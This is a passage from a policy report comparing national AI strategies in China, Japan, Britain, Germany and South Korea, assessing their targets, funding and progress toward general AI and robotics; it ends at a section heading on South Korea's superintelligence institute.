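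Zeng would have doubted the industry figures anyway, because local officials in China often inflate economic data. His broader claim in 2020 that foreigners vastly exaggerated China's progress in AI has proved less accurate than his account of how the provinces behaved.

### The missing language models

The State Council finished its plan on 8 July 2017, less than four weeks after researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The plan does not mention such models. Its approach to language understanding relied on grammar, word concepts and "deep semantic analysis", supported by the knowledge maps. It lists unsupervised learning, which is close to the way language models learn from raw text, but only as one of many learning methods.

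ICOT had made a similar mistake with logic programming, and it did Japan far more harm because ICOT had built its hardware, programming language and applications around that one idea. The Chinese plan named so many directions that it committed nobody to any of them, so researchers could switch when language models began to work. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which the science ministry and the city helped set up in 2018, produced a model called Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. Tang Jie, who led that work, also co-founded the AI company Zhipu. Yang Zhilin, who contributed to the model, later founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. The plan's list of research topics did little to produce any of these companies, but public money for people and institutions helped at least two of them.

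Chinese companies now make the best open-weight models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (December 2026) calculated from benchmark scores that Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, while the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, where Epoch AI (October 2026) estimated it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

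Both estimates leave out unreleased models. The leading American laboratories have some that are stronger than anything they sell, so China is probably more than three months behind the true frontier. Even so, the gap is small for a country that admitted in 2017 to having no major original results and that cannot freely buy the best chips. On this evidence, however, China is still second, short of its 2030 goal of first place.

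### AI Plus

In August 2025 the State Council issued its most important AI policy since 2017, known as "AI Plus". The name refers to combining AI with other fields, such as manufacturing. *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), translated by CSET, lists six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, government, and international cooperation. The "penetration rate" of AI agents and new smart devices is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. By 2035 China is to have a fully "intelligent" economy and society.

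It is unclear exactly what these percentages measure. Sheehan asked several people, some of them Chinese with a background in law or policy, whether the percentages applied to the six fields or to the whole economy, and got different answers. The difficulty of the target also depends on what counts as a device. Reaching 70% may take little more than the normal replacement of old phones if a new phone with a built-in assistant is enough, but it is extremely ambitious if a company has to hand real work to an agent. China's internet registry counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, though occasional chatbot use is different from both of these.

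Sheehan thinks the targets are "borderline impossible" and doubts that the policy will speed up adoption much. Call-and-response worked when local governments had cash and investors trusted Beijing's signals. Since then, income from land sales has fallen, and a long crackdown on technology companies has made investors wary. Fitting AI into a factory is also much harder than getting a restaurant to take orders through an app. But he notes that the richest cities still have money, that China's factories and robot makers are close together, and that officials may be bolder about trying things the State Council has publicly approved. Ministries have at least begun to respond in the usual way. A follow-up plan in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* includes selecting 1,000 model companies.

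The council was already worried about jobs in 2017, when it planned mainly to study the changes and retrain workers whose simple, repetitive jobs AI would take over. Under AI Plus, it still plans to train workers, but it also wants agents to fill positions that are dangerous or short of workers, and resources for innovation to go to fields likely to create employment. Sheehan connects the concern with protests by drivers in Wuhan against Baidu's driverless taxis.

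### The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030

The national five-year plan of March 2026 made AI Plus part of China's general economic strategy. In DigiChina's forum, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counted 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Yet Caixin Global found the new plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". In EUCLERA's English version, *15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030)*, AI has its own action programme, but none of the 20 headline indicators measures it. The closest is the digital economy's share of national output, which is to rise from 10.5% to 12.5%.

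The government promises only feasibility studies for very large AI computing clusters. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told the same forum that American export controls had pushed planners to get more out of the chips China already has by pooling them nationally and sending work to data centres with spare capacity. This approach is sensible, and it does more for companies that want to use AI than for those that want to train the largest possible model.

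China's 15th Five-Year Plan mentions general AI in half a sentence. It states that the government will encourage work on agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, and interprets "exploring" as a sign that Beijing doubts larger models alone will achieve it. The Politburo, the Communist Party's main decision-making body, had already told officials in April 2023 to take the development of general AI seriously and guard against its risks. The city of Beijing published measures to promote general AI a month later.

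The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI", which need not match humans at any particular task. A commenter on the forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* pointed out that the phrase had been in Chinese plans since 2017. It appears in the 2017 plan's entry on big-data intelligence, but the translators wrote "common AI", so few readers of the translation would have noticed it.

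### Diffusion or general AI

On one reading, China's government wants to spread useful AI through the economy and is content to let others pursue AGI. The dated targets are all for adoption. Neither AI Plus nor the government's work report for 2026 mentions AGI as the source of the changes it describes. Sheehan argues that a plan like AI Plus directs the largest share of the state's scarce money, chips and talent, so its emphasis on applications probably reflects the leadership's real priority.

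The other reading is that China is also pursuing AGI but has reasons to be quiet about it. Sheehan does not rule out the suggestion, made by the analyst Julian Gewirtz and others, that the public emphasis on applications could be a smokescreen. Public evidence also supports this reading. The state has backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence since 2020. Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, has said publicly that he wants to build AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's primary goal in February 2025, when Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years.

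These readings conflict less than they seem to. Chinese companies are plainly trying to build general AI and the government allows it, but how much the state would give up for it is uncertain. The best test is how China allocates its advanced chips, because it has too few of them and a chip training a frontier model cannot run a hospital's diagnostic software at the same time. A secret AGI programme on the scale that the American commission of 2024 envisaged would need an enormous number. The government does not disclose how chips are divided between training frontier models and running applications, so for now the argument that China is prioritising diffusion rests mainly on what the government has chosen to publish.

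## Japan's Moonshot goals and its robot plan

In January 2020 Japan's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, chose research goals for 2050 and worked back from them to milestones for 2030. The programme, called Moonshot, now has ten goals, on subjects including pancreatic cancer, quantum computers and weather control. Public money for a goal lasts ten years at most, and the council can end it after five. The AI and robot projects began in December 2020, so their funding will stop around the end of 2030, twenty years before the goals' target date, and the programme can meet only the 2030 milestones by itself.

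Two of the goals split the field between augmentation and autonomy. Goal 1 is meant to free people from the limits of "body, brain, space, and time", mainly through avatars, which are robots or on-screen characters that a person operates from a distance. Goal 3 is meant to produce robots that learn and act on their own alongside people. The official English wording of the original milestones is in the Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 1* and *Moonshot Goal 3*. The council replaced all of them in late 2025:

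| Goal | Milestone for 2030, as first set | What the council did in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "allow one person to operate more than 10 avatars for one task", as fast and as accurately as a single one | Changed it to several people operating 10 or more avatars or robots on several tasks, safely and reliably |
| 1 | Anyone willing can "augment their physical, cognitive, and perceptional capabilities for specific tasks" | Split it into trials of remote work by avatar, of reading imagined letters or pictures from the brain, and of treatment by devices inside the body |
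| 3 | Robots that "behave well with humans under certain conditions", with over 90% of people comfortable around them | Dropped it |
| 3 | "an automated AI robot system that aims to support the process of discovery" in science, on specific problems | Dropped it |
| 3 | Robots that "operate unattended under human supervision in specific circumstances" | Dropped it |

Goal 3 got two new milestones instead, which its new director, Yasuo Kuniyoshi, sets out in *Moonshot Goal3 PD's policy*. One is to build a prototype "general-purpose autonomous humanoid" that can finish a series of tasks in a particular kind of place, with some human help, and is good enough to attract private investors. The other is to lay the foundations for a robot that can adapt to any situation.

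### One operator, many avatars

The roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, known for building a mechanical double of himself, runs the most visible Goal 1 project. His team builds avatars that look and move like people. The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), which funds both goals, explains in *Development of a CA which has a humanlike presence and a lifelikeness* that the operator uses an immersive interface and software turns the operator's intentions and emotions into gestures. The operator therefore doesn't have to steer each joint. This automation could also let one person run many avatars. A receptionist spends much of the day waiting, for example, so an operator can attend to whichever avatar has a visitor while software runs the others.

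ATR's *The Ishiguro Project* gives a shortage of workers as the reason for this work. People caring for a relative, or who need care themselves, could work from home through an avatar. In one café, people who have difficulty holding an ordinary job have already worked for long periods by operating robots. Ishiguro's avatars gave more than 18,000 performances at the 2025 World Expo in Osaka, and his start-up is working with a convenience store operator on avatars that serve customers.

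By the time of the council's five-year review of Goal 1, one person had operated 20 avatars on a simple task, about twice what the milestone required. The council gave no figures for speed or accuracy, so it is unclear whether the milestone was fully met. The new targets are only partly the step up that the council's summary of the reviews describes. Doing several tasks at once is harder, but "several people" operating ten avatars might mean five people with two each, which is far less impressive than one person with ten.

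The new target also depends on networks that can connect many operators to many avatars. *目標１「2050年までに、人が身体、脳、空間、時間の制約から解放された社会を実現」* (Hagita, 2026), a progress report on Goal 1, records that the project responsible for these networks had met its early milestones but lacked an adequate overall design for the next stage and needed new people. Reviewers nevertheless gave all seven Goal 1 projects one of the top two grades and cut none. Norihiro Hagita, the goal's director, was on the panel that graded the projects, so the grades are not independent.

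Hagita's team plans two commercial services for 2030, one for people who want to work through avatars and one for people who need help to live independently. Chip and food factories are early candidates for the first service because an avatar could stay inside the clean areas, which workers can spend over half an hour getting in and out of.

### From comfortable robots to humanoids

Goal 3 changed much more. All eight of its remaining projects ended in November 2025, including five that had received the top grade. Three others on JST's list of past projects do not appear in the final review and had probably ended earlier. One of them fitted living creatures with tiny sensors and controllers.

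The most successful surviving project is AIREC, a humanoid from Waseda University intended for housework and care. It learns through a method called deep predictive learning. A person first guides the robot through a task, and a neural network learns to predict its camera and joint readings a moment ahead. The robot then moves to match those predictions and corrects itself when the actual readings differ. According to JST's final review, *プロジェクト外部評価（事後評価）について（目標３）*, AIREC performed a variety of movements with a high success rate after relatively little training. A project on robots for disaster sites did worse because part of its work had only reached the stage of identifying the problems.

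The council explained the change by pointing to American and Chinese companies, which had begun connecting generative AI to humanoid robots and testing them in factories and warehouses. Hardly anyone had expected this when the goals were set. In its review of Goal 3, the council also argued for a human shape because tools, doors and stairs are made for people. JST then held a new competition, which received 53 applications, and chose 14 projects, including AIREC under a new leader. The three largest can receive up to 3 billion yen each over five years, four medium ones up to 1 billion each, and seven small ones up to 100 million each over about three years. The total is at most 13.7 billion yen, or roughly $84 million.

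The old milestone on people's comfort with robots contained the only number in Goal 3, and it was dropped without any published result. The council reported prototypes that could help with housework and nursing under certain conditions, but not how many people felt at ease with them. The milestone on unattended robots was worded so loosely that Baidu's driverless taxis in Wuhan would arguably meet it. Goal 3's own evidence was a robot that practised installing solar panels on a simulated lunar surface.

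Kuniyoshi's example of what a robot should manage by 2030 is much more concrete. Asked to dress someone, it would:

1. take a garment out of a drawer, spread it out and undo the buttons
2. help the person into it, responding to them as it goes
3. fasten the buttons, even if a sleeve turns inside out or the clothes were not where they should have been.

Dressing was only an example, and applicants could choose any task useful in practice. They had to propose the conditions for it and the mishaps that would test the robot. DARPA specified its vehicle similarly in 1983, but in the Japanese programme each team writes its own test and there is no common pass mark. The council has told the programme to develop benchmarks that allow comparison with foreign robots.

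Robots in 2026 were still some way from this. Kuniyoshi wrote that humanoids could do specific tasks after extensive training and tuning, but had to be trained and tuned again whenever the task changed. He thought getting further would take a breakthrough, so his call for proposals ruled out projects that only trained a robot to perform particular actions. In November 2026 the AI100 report, part of a long-running study of the field, still listed AI with a body among the open grand challenges.

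### The discovery milestone

Kanako Harada's project at the University of Tokyo came closest to automating science. In a loop like the one planned for the Genesis Mission, software proposed hypotheses, a robot tested them and the results shaped the next ones. The loop produced new candidate substances to help plants withstand harsh conditions and new candidate mixtures for growing cells. Yoshitaka Ushiku's project, which aimed for Nobel-level research by 2050, got a lower grade. It had greatly improved the yield of compounds that AI suggested, but reviewers thought it had not shown how a machine would supply or supplement a researcher's flashes of insight.

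Whether Harada's robots met the milestone depends partly on whether the English or the Japanese version is used. The official English version requires a system that supports discovery, and the robots plainly did that. The Japanese version requires a robot that itself aims to discover principles and solutions automatically, though it does not have to succeed. Harada's team translated it that way in *Co-evolution of Human and AI-Robots to Expand Science Frontiers*.

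Outside Japan, AI was meanwhile being used for more of the reasoning in research. In September 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude model had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR. CNN (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that nobody yet knew what the system did. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, considered the finding essentially the same as unpublished work by the team there, and thought people had probably guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. If the agents did find the system largely by themselves, they came nearer to automatic discovery than the Japanese robots had, but they worked from existing data, while Harada's robots also did the laboratory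 work, which is slower and harder to automate.

The council therefore dropped its discovery milestone about a year before the first plausible claims that AI had met the stricter version. It kept the 2050 goal of automated discovery and let applicants propose scientific experiments as a task for their humanoids, but none of the 14 new projects is mainly about science.

### Noetra and ten million robots

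In July 2026 the government added a far larger plan. It aims to have 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, run by a sovereign model, meaning one built in Japan so that the country does not depend on foreign ones. CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026) put the investment in the model at about $6 billion. According to Li's *本土模型+千万机器人！日本祭出"主权AI"大计，2.3万亿美元押未来*, the state will pay up to 1 trillion yen over five years, and officials will check progress every year before releasing more. The maximum is about 73 times the most that the 14 new Moonshot projects can receive.

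Japan plans to use the robots in 18 sectors. eWeek's *Japan Wants 10 Million AI Robots Operating by 2040* lists manufacturing, infrastructure maintenance, healthcare, caregiving, disaster response and defence. Restaurants and food manufacturing are recent additions. *Noetra powers Japan's ambitious march toward a robot workforce* (Udinmwen, 2026) also mentions nursing.

A company called Noetra will build the model. SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda are its main shareholders, and 44 companies are taking part. It plans to use about 27,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, according to Hsiao (2026), in *Japan steps up sovereign AI ambitions as Noetra launches multimodal AI project*. The Taiwanese news service 台灣產經新聞網, in *日本44家巨頭結盟共組「Noetra」，斥資兆圓打造國家級AI平台，確立技術主權！* (2026), gives this timetable:

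| By | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2027 | First public version of the basic model |
| Later versions | Handling of images, speech and other kinds of data |
| 2028 | A computing centre in Sakai, near Osaka |
| 2030 | A "brain" that understands and predicts the physical world, for factories, robots and vehicles |
| 2040 | Over 30% of a world robot market worth 60 trillion yen |

In November the government set a target for Japan to become the leading AI nation after the United States and China. It will declare this aim when it revises its three main national security documents, which it intends to do by the end of 2026, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026). The outline also calls for less reliance on foreign AI, heavy investment in self-driving vehicles and robots, and technology that other countries cannot do without. Such technology may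 matter more than the ranking, because a country in third place can still have influence if the top two need its parts.

Third place is a modest goal compared with China's for 2030, and Japan may already hold it by one measure. In Robohub's *Robotics roadmaps from around the world spotlight of the month*, Ellen Rumley and Allison Okamura rank Japan third in AI spending after the industry ministry quadrupled its budget to $8 billion. That sum appears to include support for chips, and about $2.5 billion of it was for robots.

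### Why robots rather than chatbots

The plan concentrates on physical AI, which perceives and acts in the world through robots, vehicles or machines. One reason is a shortage of workers. Japan's working-age population has been shrinking since 1995, nearly a third of its people are 65 or older, and governments have kept immigration tight. Li describes the robots as a way to fill jobs rather than just make existing workers more productive. The plan clearly chooses autonomy over augmentation, though using robots to fill vacant jobs is different from using them to replace current workers.

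Japan also has a large robot industry to build on. It made 45% of the world's industrial robots in 2022, and its factories have accumulated decades of detailed records. Those records could be valuable for training robots, which have no equivalent of the internet text that language models learned from. Jensen Huang called them a national treasure at Noetra's launch, but his company, NVIDIA, is selling Noetra its chips.

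The remaining reason is that others are too far ahead in language models. Noetra's ceiling works out to about $1.2 billion a year, a quarter of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. Noetra's chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, says he is offering the world a "third option" beside American and Chinese AI. He has also called the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra's CEO calls his robot AI startup a 'last chance' for Japan*).

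### Doubts about the plan

The target of 10 million robots by 2040 is hard to believe. According to the International Federation of Robotics, Japan had about 450,000 industrial robots in operation in 2024, and the whole world installed about 540,000 that year. Japan would have to add well over 600,000 a year on average to reach the target. This may be more feasible than it sounds, because most of the new robots may be smaller and cheaper than a welding arm, and mass production may lower prices further. But then the definition of an AI-equipped robot becomes crucial. A delivery cart with a camera might count, for example, but ten million of those would do little for nursing homes.

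It is also uncertain whether robots can work well outside factories. eWeek cites a report by the broadcaster NHK that physical AI had already run into difficulties in logistics, construction and disaster response. Barclays analysts who visited a robotics summit in June 2026 concluded that real commercial use was still far off. Noetra's model is supposed to help by letting a robot understand its surroundings instead of following a fixed program. Kuniyoshi's account of current humanoids suggests that, even with a good model, robots will need better hands, touch and ways of learning on the spot, which his much smaller programme is funding.

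Rumley and Okamura describe Japan as "playing catch-up" in humanoids, although Honda showed its walking robot Asimo in 2000. They think cheaper motors, 3D printing and more general AI have removed most of the obstacles that kept Asimo from being more than a publicity tool. Other countries benefit from the same advances. China has more than four times as many industrial robots in operation as Japan, so its factories may produce more of the kind of data Japan is relying on, and South Korea has its own physical AI targets.

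Like the Fifth Generation project, Noetra brings rival companies together, now under the successor to the ministry that oversaw that project. It is buying standard chips instead of designing its own, so its software should not end up running only on obsolete machines, but Japan's sovereign model will depend on an American supplier. Persuading 44 companies to share factory data with competitors may be harder than getting the chips. Noetra promises them a closed system inside Japan, which protects their data from foreigners but not necessarily from the other participating companies.

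Avatars could supply some of the missing data. Hagita's plan includes sharing recordings of remotely operated robots with Goal 3, whose robots could use them to learn how people handle objects. If that works, people who returned to work through Goal 1 will be helping to train robots that can do their jobs autonomously.

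## Britain and Germany: plans without a target for general AI

Neither Britain nor Germany has set a date for general AI, although both are strong in AI research and Google DeepMind, one of the companies trying to build it, is based in London. Their targets are mostly for computing power, skills and the use of AI. But Germany also wants a frontier model by 2030, and Britain has set up a unit to gain a stake in frontier AI.

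### Britain's choices in 2021

In January 2021 a committee of independent experts gave the British government 16 recommendations in the UK AI Council's *AI Roadmap*. The council argued that Britain "cannot, and need not try to, compete equally in all economic sectors". Among the research it favoured were:

- AI that can explain its decisions
- partnerships between people and AI
- systems that learn from small sets of data
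- "digital twins", computer copies of real things such as a power grid, on which AI can try out changes
- new materials for storing energy.

The council attributed recent progress in AI largely to data, networks and computing power growing by factors of a million or more. Yet it wanted the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI, to "leap-frog" this approach. Britain could not outspend the Americans, so it made sense to look for an alternative, but the leading models of 2026 still come from scaling up data, networks and computing power.

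Few of the recommendations included figures. The council thought demand would justify five to ten times as many places on advanced AI courses as an official review had proposed in 2017. The government now counts 200,000 students in AI-related higher education, but that figure evidently covers many more kinds of course, so it does not show whether the increase happened.

The National AI Strategy followed in September 2021, with a ten-year horizon. In it, the government promised to take seriously the long-term risk of an AGI whose goals conflict with people's. It planned to monitor and steer general AI but not to build it. The strategy set no numerical targets for its ten-year aims, such as more discoveries and wider benefits from AI, but it gave dates for some tasks. One of these, a white paper on regulation, was due in early 2022 and came out in March 2023.

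### Five scenarios for 2030

In October 2023, shortly before Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, the Government Office for Science published the paper *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. Officials and outside experts identified five major uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and control it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how countries would get along. They combined different outcomes for these into five scenarios for 2030. They left out major new government policies so that ministers could test their own ideas against each scenario.

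| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Compared with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable advanced AI | Open-source agents plan complex tasks, set their own sub-goals and learn to use other software | Agents like this exist, and the best open-weight models are only months behind |
| AI disrupts the workforce | Capable but narrow systems, controlled by technology companies, automate jobs | The leading systems are already general |
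| AI "Wild West" | Many owners, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems | There are many owners, but the systems are more capable than this |
| Advanced AI on a knife edge | Very general systems spread quickly, and one may be too general to evaluate for every use | The capability is close, though adoption is slower |
| AI disappoints | The frontier is only just beyond the generative AI of 2023 | Passed, though many companies still struggle to use AI well |

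AI has already exceeded the low and middle assumptions about capability, four years early, and the same is true of autonomy. The agents that searched DNA databases for Anthropic did roughly what the first scenario imagined, though with some human guidance. The difficulty of evaluation described in the fourth scenario has also arisen with GPT-6 Astra.

This means a minister who still prepares equally for all five scenarios is wasting effort on at least one. It does not make the scenarios failed forecasts, because they had no probabilities.

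### The Action Plan

The UK government changed course in January 2025, when it accepted 50 recommendations made by the technology investor Matt Clifford in the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025). Clifford wanted Britain to be "an AI maker, not an AI taker", with its own companies at the frontier by the end of the decade. He correctly expected agents "very soon". He suggested AI for science and robotics as promising fields, but left a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to choose the "concentrated bets".

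Clifford thought this would take something like Japan's MITI in the 1960s. MITI was then mostly helping companies catch up with existing technology. It had much more difficulty in the 1980s, when it tried to invent the next generation of computers, and competing at the frontier of AI is probably closer to that.

A year later the government reported in *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026) that it had met 38 of the 50 commitments. These are some of the measurable ones, with a training goal that ministers later raised:

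| Goal | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|
| At least 20 times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030 | 21 exaflops, up from 2 in 2024, against a target of 420 |
| AI skills for 10 million workers by 2030 | Over 1 million courses delivered |
| At least one AI Growth Zone, where data centres get faster planning approval and power | Five designated |
| A larger AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models | Over 100 researchers, 30 models tested |
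| A unit to win Britain a stake in frontier AI | Up to £500 million available, with the next phase due in April 2026 |

An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. Most of the increase in the computing figures, which are from a UK government infographic, came from Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol that the previous government had funded in 2023. The remaining 20-fold increase may also achieve less than it seems to, because Clifford assumed that computing requirements would keep growing fourfold a year, or about a thousandfold over five years. At that rate, a system 20 times larger would meet a share of those requirements only about a fiftieth as large as today's. Clifford called this having to "run to stand still", and expected most of Britain's computing power to come from private data centres and from abroad.

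One person can take several courses, so the number of courses can exceed the number of workers with new skills. The count of 38 also treats unequal tasks as equal. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called the result "a solid C; perhaps even a B minus", and noted that the government had met only half of the recommendations on regulation.

The clearest practical result is in hospitals, where AI now assists with a third of the National Health Service's chest X-rays, or 2.4 million scans. Most of the tools for public services also augment staff, including one that writes up officials' meetings. AI may go further in planning permission. The government first wants to halve the time that simple applications take, but its longer-term ambition is for "near-instant decisions", which would leave little time for a human planner to make them.

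Much of the research money goes through UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of science, which plans to spend over £1.6 billion directly on AI. It wants Britain to lead the world in five areas by 2031: explainable AI, systems that keep a human in the loop, agents, AI that runs on local devices instead of in data centres, and AI that uses less energy. Explainability was also a priority in 2021, but agents are new, and they are in tension with the aim of keeping a human in the loop. UKRI set no figures for leadership in any of these areas, so its promised delivery plan will have to supply them if anyone is to check the result.

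### A tenth of German output

Germany's High-Tech Agenda of July 2025 covers six key technologies, including AI. The government published a roadmap for each after 26 meetings with officials, researchers and companies between January and April 2026, according to BayFOR's *High-Tech Agenda Germany*. The AI roadmap, Hightech Agenda Deutschland's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), opens with the goal of making 10% of economic output "KI-basiert" (AI-based) by 2030.

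The government did not define "AI-based", and the definition could change the result enormously. Suppose a factory adds €100 million of value a year and pays €500,000 for AI software that schedules its machines. The software raises the factory's output by €2 million. A statistician could count any of these sums:

1. €100 million, if everything a company produces is AI-based once it uses AI. Germany had probably met the target on this definition before the roadmap came out. The industry association Bitkom found that 36% of companies used AI, in *Durchbruch bei Künstlicher Intelligenz* (2025).
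2. €2 million, if only the extra output counts. This is the most useful figure, but someone has to estimate what the factory would have produced without the software.
3. €500,000, if only sales of AI count.

A tenth of Germany's present output is about €450 billion. One forecast in the roadmap is that the German AI market will be worth €53 billion in 2032, which would be far below the target. In another, AI could contribute €440 billion in 2034, three quarters of it from higher productivity. By that broader measure, Germany might get close to its target, but four years late and only if it achieved all of that potential.

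The 10% goal was already in the High-Tech Agenda, and a consultation questionnaire on the website of ErUM-Data-Hub, a network for physics data, asked how important respondents thought it was. The roadmap was an opportunity to define it. Instead, the government set milestones for other things:

| By | Milestone |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Access to a powerful foundation model in Germany |
| 2028 | At least three European frontier AI laboratories |
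| 2028 | Over 70% of health and care institutions use AI to help write their records |
| 2029 | Over 50% of small and medium-sized manufacturers use AI in their core processes |
| 2030 | 4,000 AI start-ups, four times as many as in 2025 |
| 2030 | At least four times as much computing capacity for AI and scientific supercomputing |
| 2030 | One of the next leading AI models, systems or tools |

Several of these targets are much easier to check than the main goal, but reaching them all would not show that AI accounted for a tenth of output. The research ministry says it starts from the desired outcome and works back to the measures needed, as DARPA did in 1983. But unlike DARPA's plan, the roadmap has no calculation linking 4,000 start-ups or 50% of manufacturers to 10% of output.

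The Commission of Experts for Research and Innovation (EFI), which advises the German government, had already recommended in *Mit der Hightech-Agenda Impulse für private Investitionen in Forschung und Innovation setzen* (February 2026) that the government systematically record how key technologies are used. The ministry calls the roadmap a first version, so such a measure could still be added.

The ministry chose to focus research on robots that can do several jobs, industrial AI, methods inspired by the brain, and "world models". It is also running a competition for laboratories with unconventional designs, a reasonable approach for a country unlikely to win by building the largest version of today's models. The 2030 milestone for a leading model is vague. The model can come from elsewhere in Europe as long as Germans take part, and the government will consider its size and benchmark scores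 but has set no minimum for either. All the federal measures depend on available funding.

None of the milestones is for general AI, though the government was aware of the subject. In *Entwicklung und Anwendung von künstlicher Intelligenz in Deutschland und Europa* (2026), EFI reported that some researchers expected general AI around 2040 and others sooner, and that it could greatly increase the economic and military advantages of countries that have it.

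### Niches and dependence

Supporters of the British approach think a medium-sized country gains more from using AI well than from joining a race it will probably lose. In January 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said of data centres that "we shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far?* Clifford argued that Britain would benefit greatly from today's models even if progress slowed. He also cited the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues that the countries that spread new technology most widely rose furthest in past industrial revolutions, whether or not they had invented it.

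A niche can also give a country influence over technology it doesn't own. Clifford credited the AI Security Institute with giving Britain this influence, as the first such body to test frontier models before their release. In June 2026 the government chose another niche, chips. Its *A decisive shift to power British AI* set out £1.1 billion for hardware, including a £750 million supercomputer and a promise to buy £150 million of novel chips from start-ups and British designers.

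The weakness of this approach became obvious the same month, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. British companies that had started building on them lost access overnight. A guest author wrote in the University of Bristol's *UK Sovereign AI* that if you rent your AI from abroad, someone else can switch it off.

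Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, said Britain needed a realistic plan for its own capabilities or risked losing access "at the whim of its partners", Computer Weekly reported. The government's Council for Science and Technology warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026). But the council also asked for trusted access to leading models (EconoTimes, 2026), so it did not expect Britain to replace them all. South Korea has gone further by funding its own sovereign models.

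More domestic computing power would not by itself have solved the problem in June, because Anthropic's models would still have been unavailable. Open-weight models would have helped more, since nobody can withdraw a copy that a company has already downloaded. Switching to the best of them, which is Chinese, would set most users back only a few months, but cybersecurity users would lose more, so dependence is less worrying for a hospital or a manufacturer than for an intelligence agency. Relying on these models also assumes that foreign companies will keep releasing them. In SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government's AI Sovereignty Plan*, Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting said that open-weight models and domestic hosting can give businesses considerable independence, but that a strategic dependency remains while foreign companies control the most capable models.

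In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the AI Security Institute and £60 million for investment in British AI companies. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain could not "afford to rely entirely on technology built overseas". The package also included £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the laboratory with up to £200 million in credits for their models.

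## South Korea: a plan that names AGI and superintelligence

South Korea is trying to build the kind of leading model that Britain mostly expects to get from abroad. Unusually, its government has also put both AGI and superintelligence into a plan with dates. In 2024 AGI was one of nine research topics and had no deadline. Two years later the government ordered a national institute to develop it. But most of the money ministers have requested since then is for catching up with the best existing models.

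### AGI gets a date

In April 2024 the Presidential Advisory Council on Science and Technology (PACST) chose nine technologies to make South Korea one of the top three countries in AI. Most of them concerned chips and the systems around them, where Korean companies are strong. The council expected early results from better processors and small, low-power models. It placed AGI in the medium to long term, along with chips modelled on the brain.

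Daum's *Korea reveals AI, bio, quantum tech roadmap* describes the goal as AI that thinks and behaves like a person, with intelligence levels "50 percent or greater than those of adult humans". This could mean at least half as intelligent as an adult or at least 50 percent more intelligent. If half is enough, GPT-5 may have met the goal in 2025, with its score of 57% on the ten-domain test.

The science ministry announced a one-trillion-won programme for AGI in January 2025, the news site 마이데일리 reported. The details are in *AI컴퓨팅 인프라 확충을 통한 국가AI역량 강화방안* (2025), which the National AI Committee (국가인공지능위원회) approved that February. The committee was worried about computing power. South Korea had about 2,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips in 2023, while Meta and Microsoft had about 150,000 each. One Korean company had taken 120 days to train a model about one-thirteenth the size of a model that an American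 company had trained in 54 days.

The committee responded with a short-term project and a long-term one. In the short-term project, a few elite teams would get data and chips to build a "World Best LLM", a large language model among the best in the world. Each team would propose its own goal, such as a Korean reasoning model or the world's cheapest small model. The committee also wanted a televised AI tournament modelled on a hit cooking show.

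The AGI programme, the long-term project, was to run from 2026 to 2032 and produce Korean technology for AGI "at the level of a skilled adult". The research would cover deep reasoning, an understanding of communities, and AI that remembers and learns without help. The ministry asked for 931.3 billion won, with all but 43.8 billion to come from the state. The programme entered a feasibility review in January 2025.

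The programme had probably not started on that scale by early 2026. The request averages about 133 billion won a year, but the government's 2026 budget had only about 60 billion won for a group of research projects that included private-led preparations for AGI, according to Asia Business Daily's *[Lee Administration's First Budget] Record-High 10.1 Trillion Won for AI*. In February 2026 the government also described the country's AGI research as small, separate efforts with no concentrated long-term investment.

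### An institute for superintelligence

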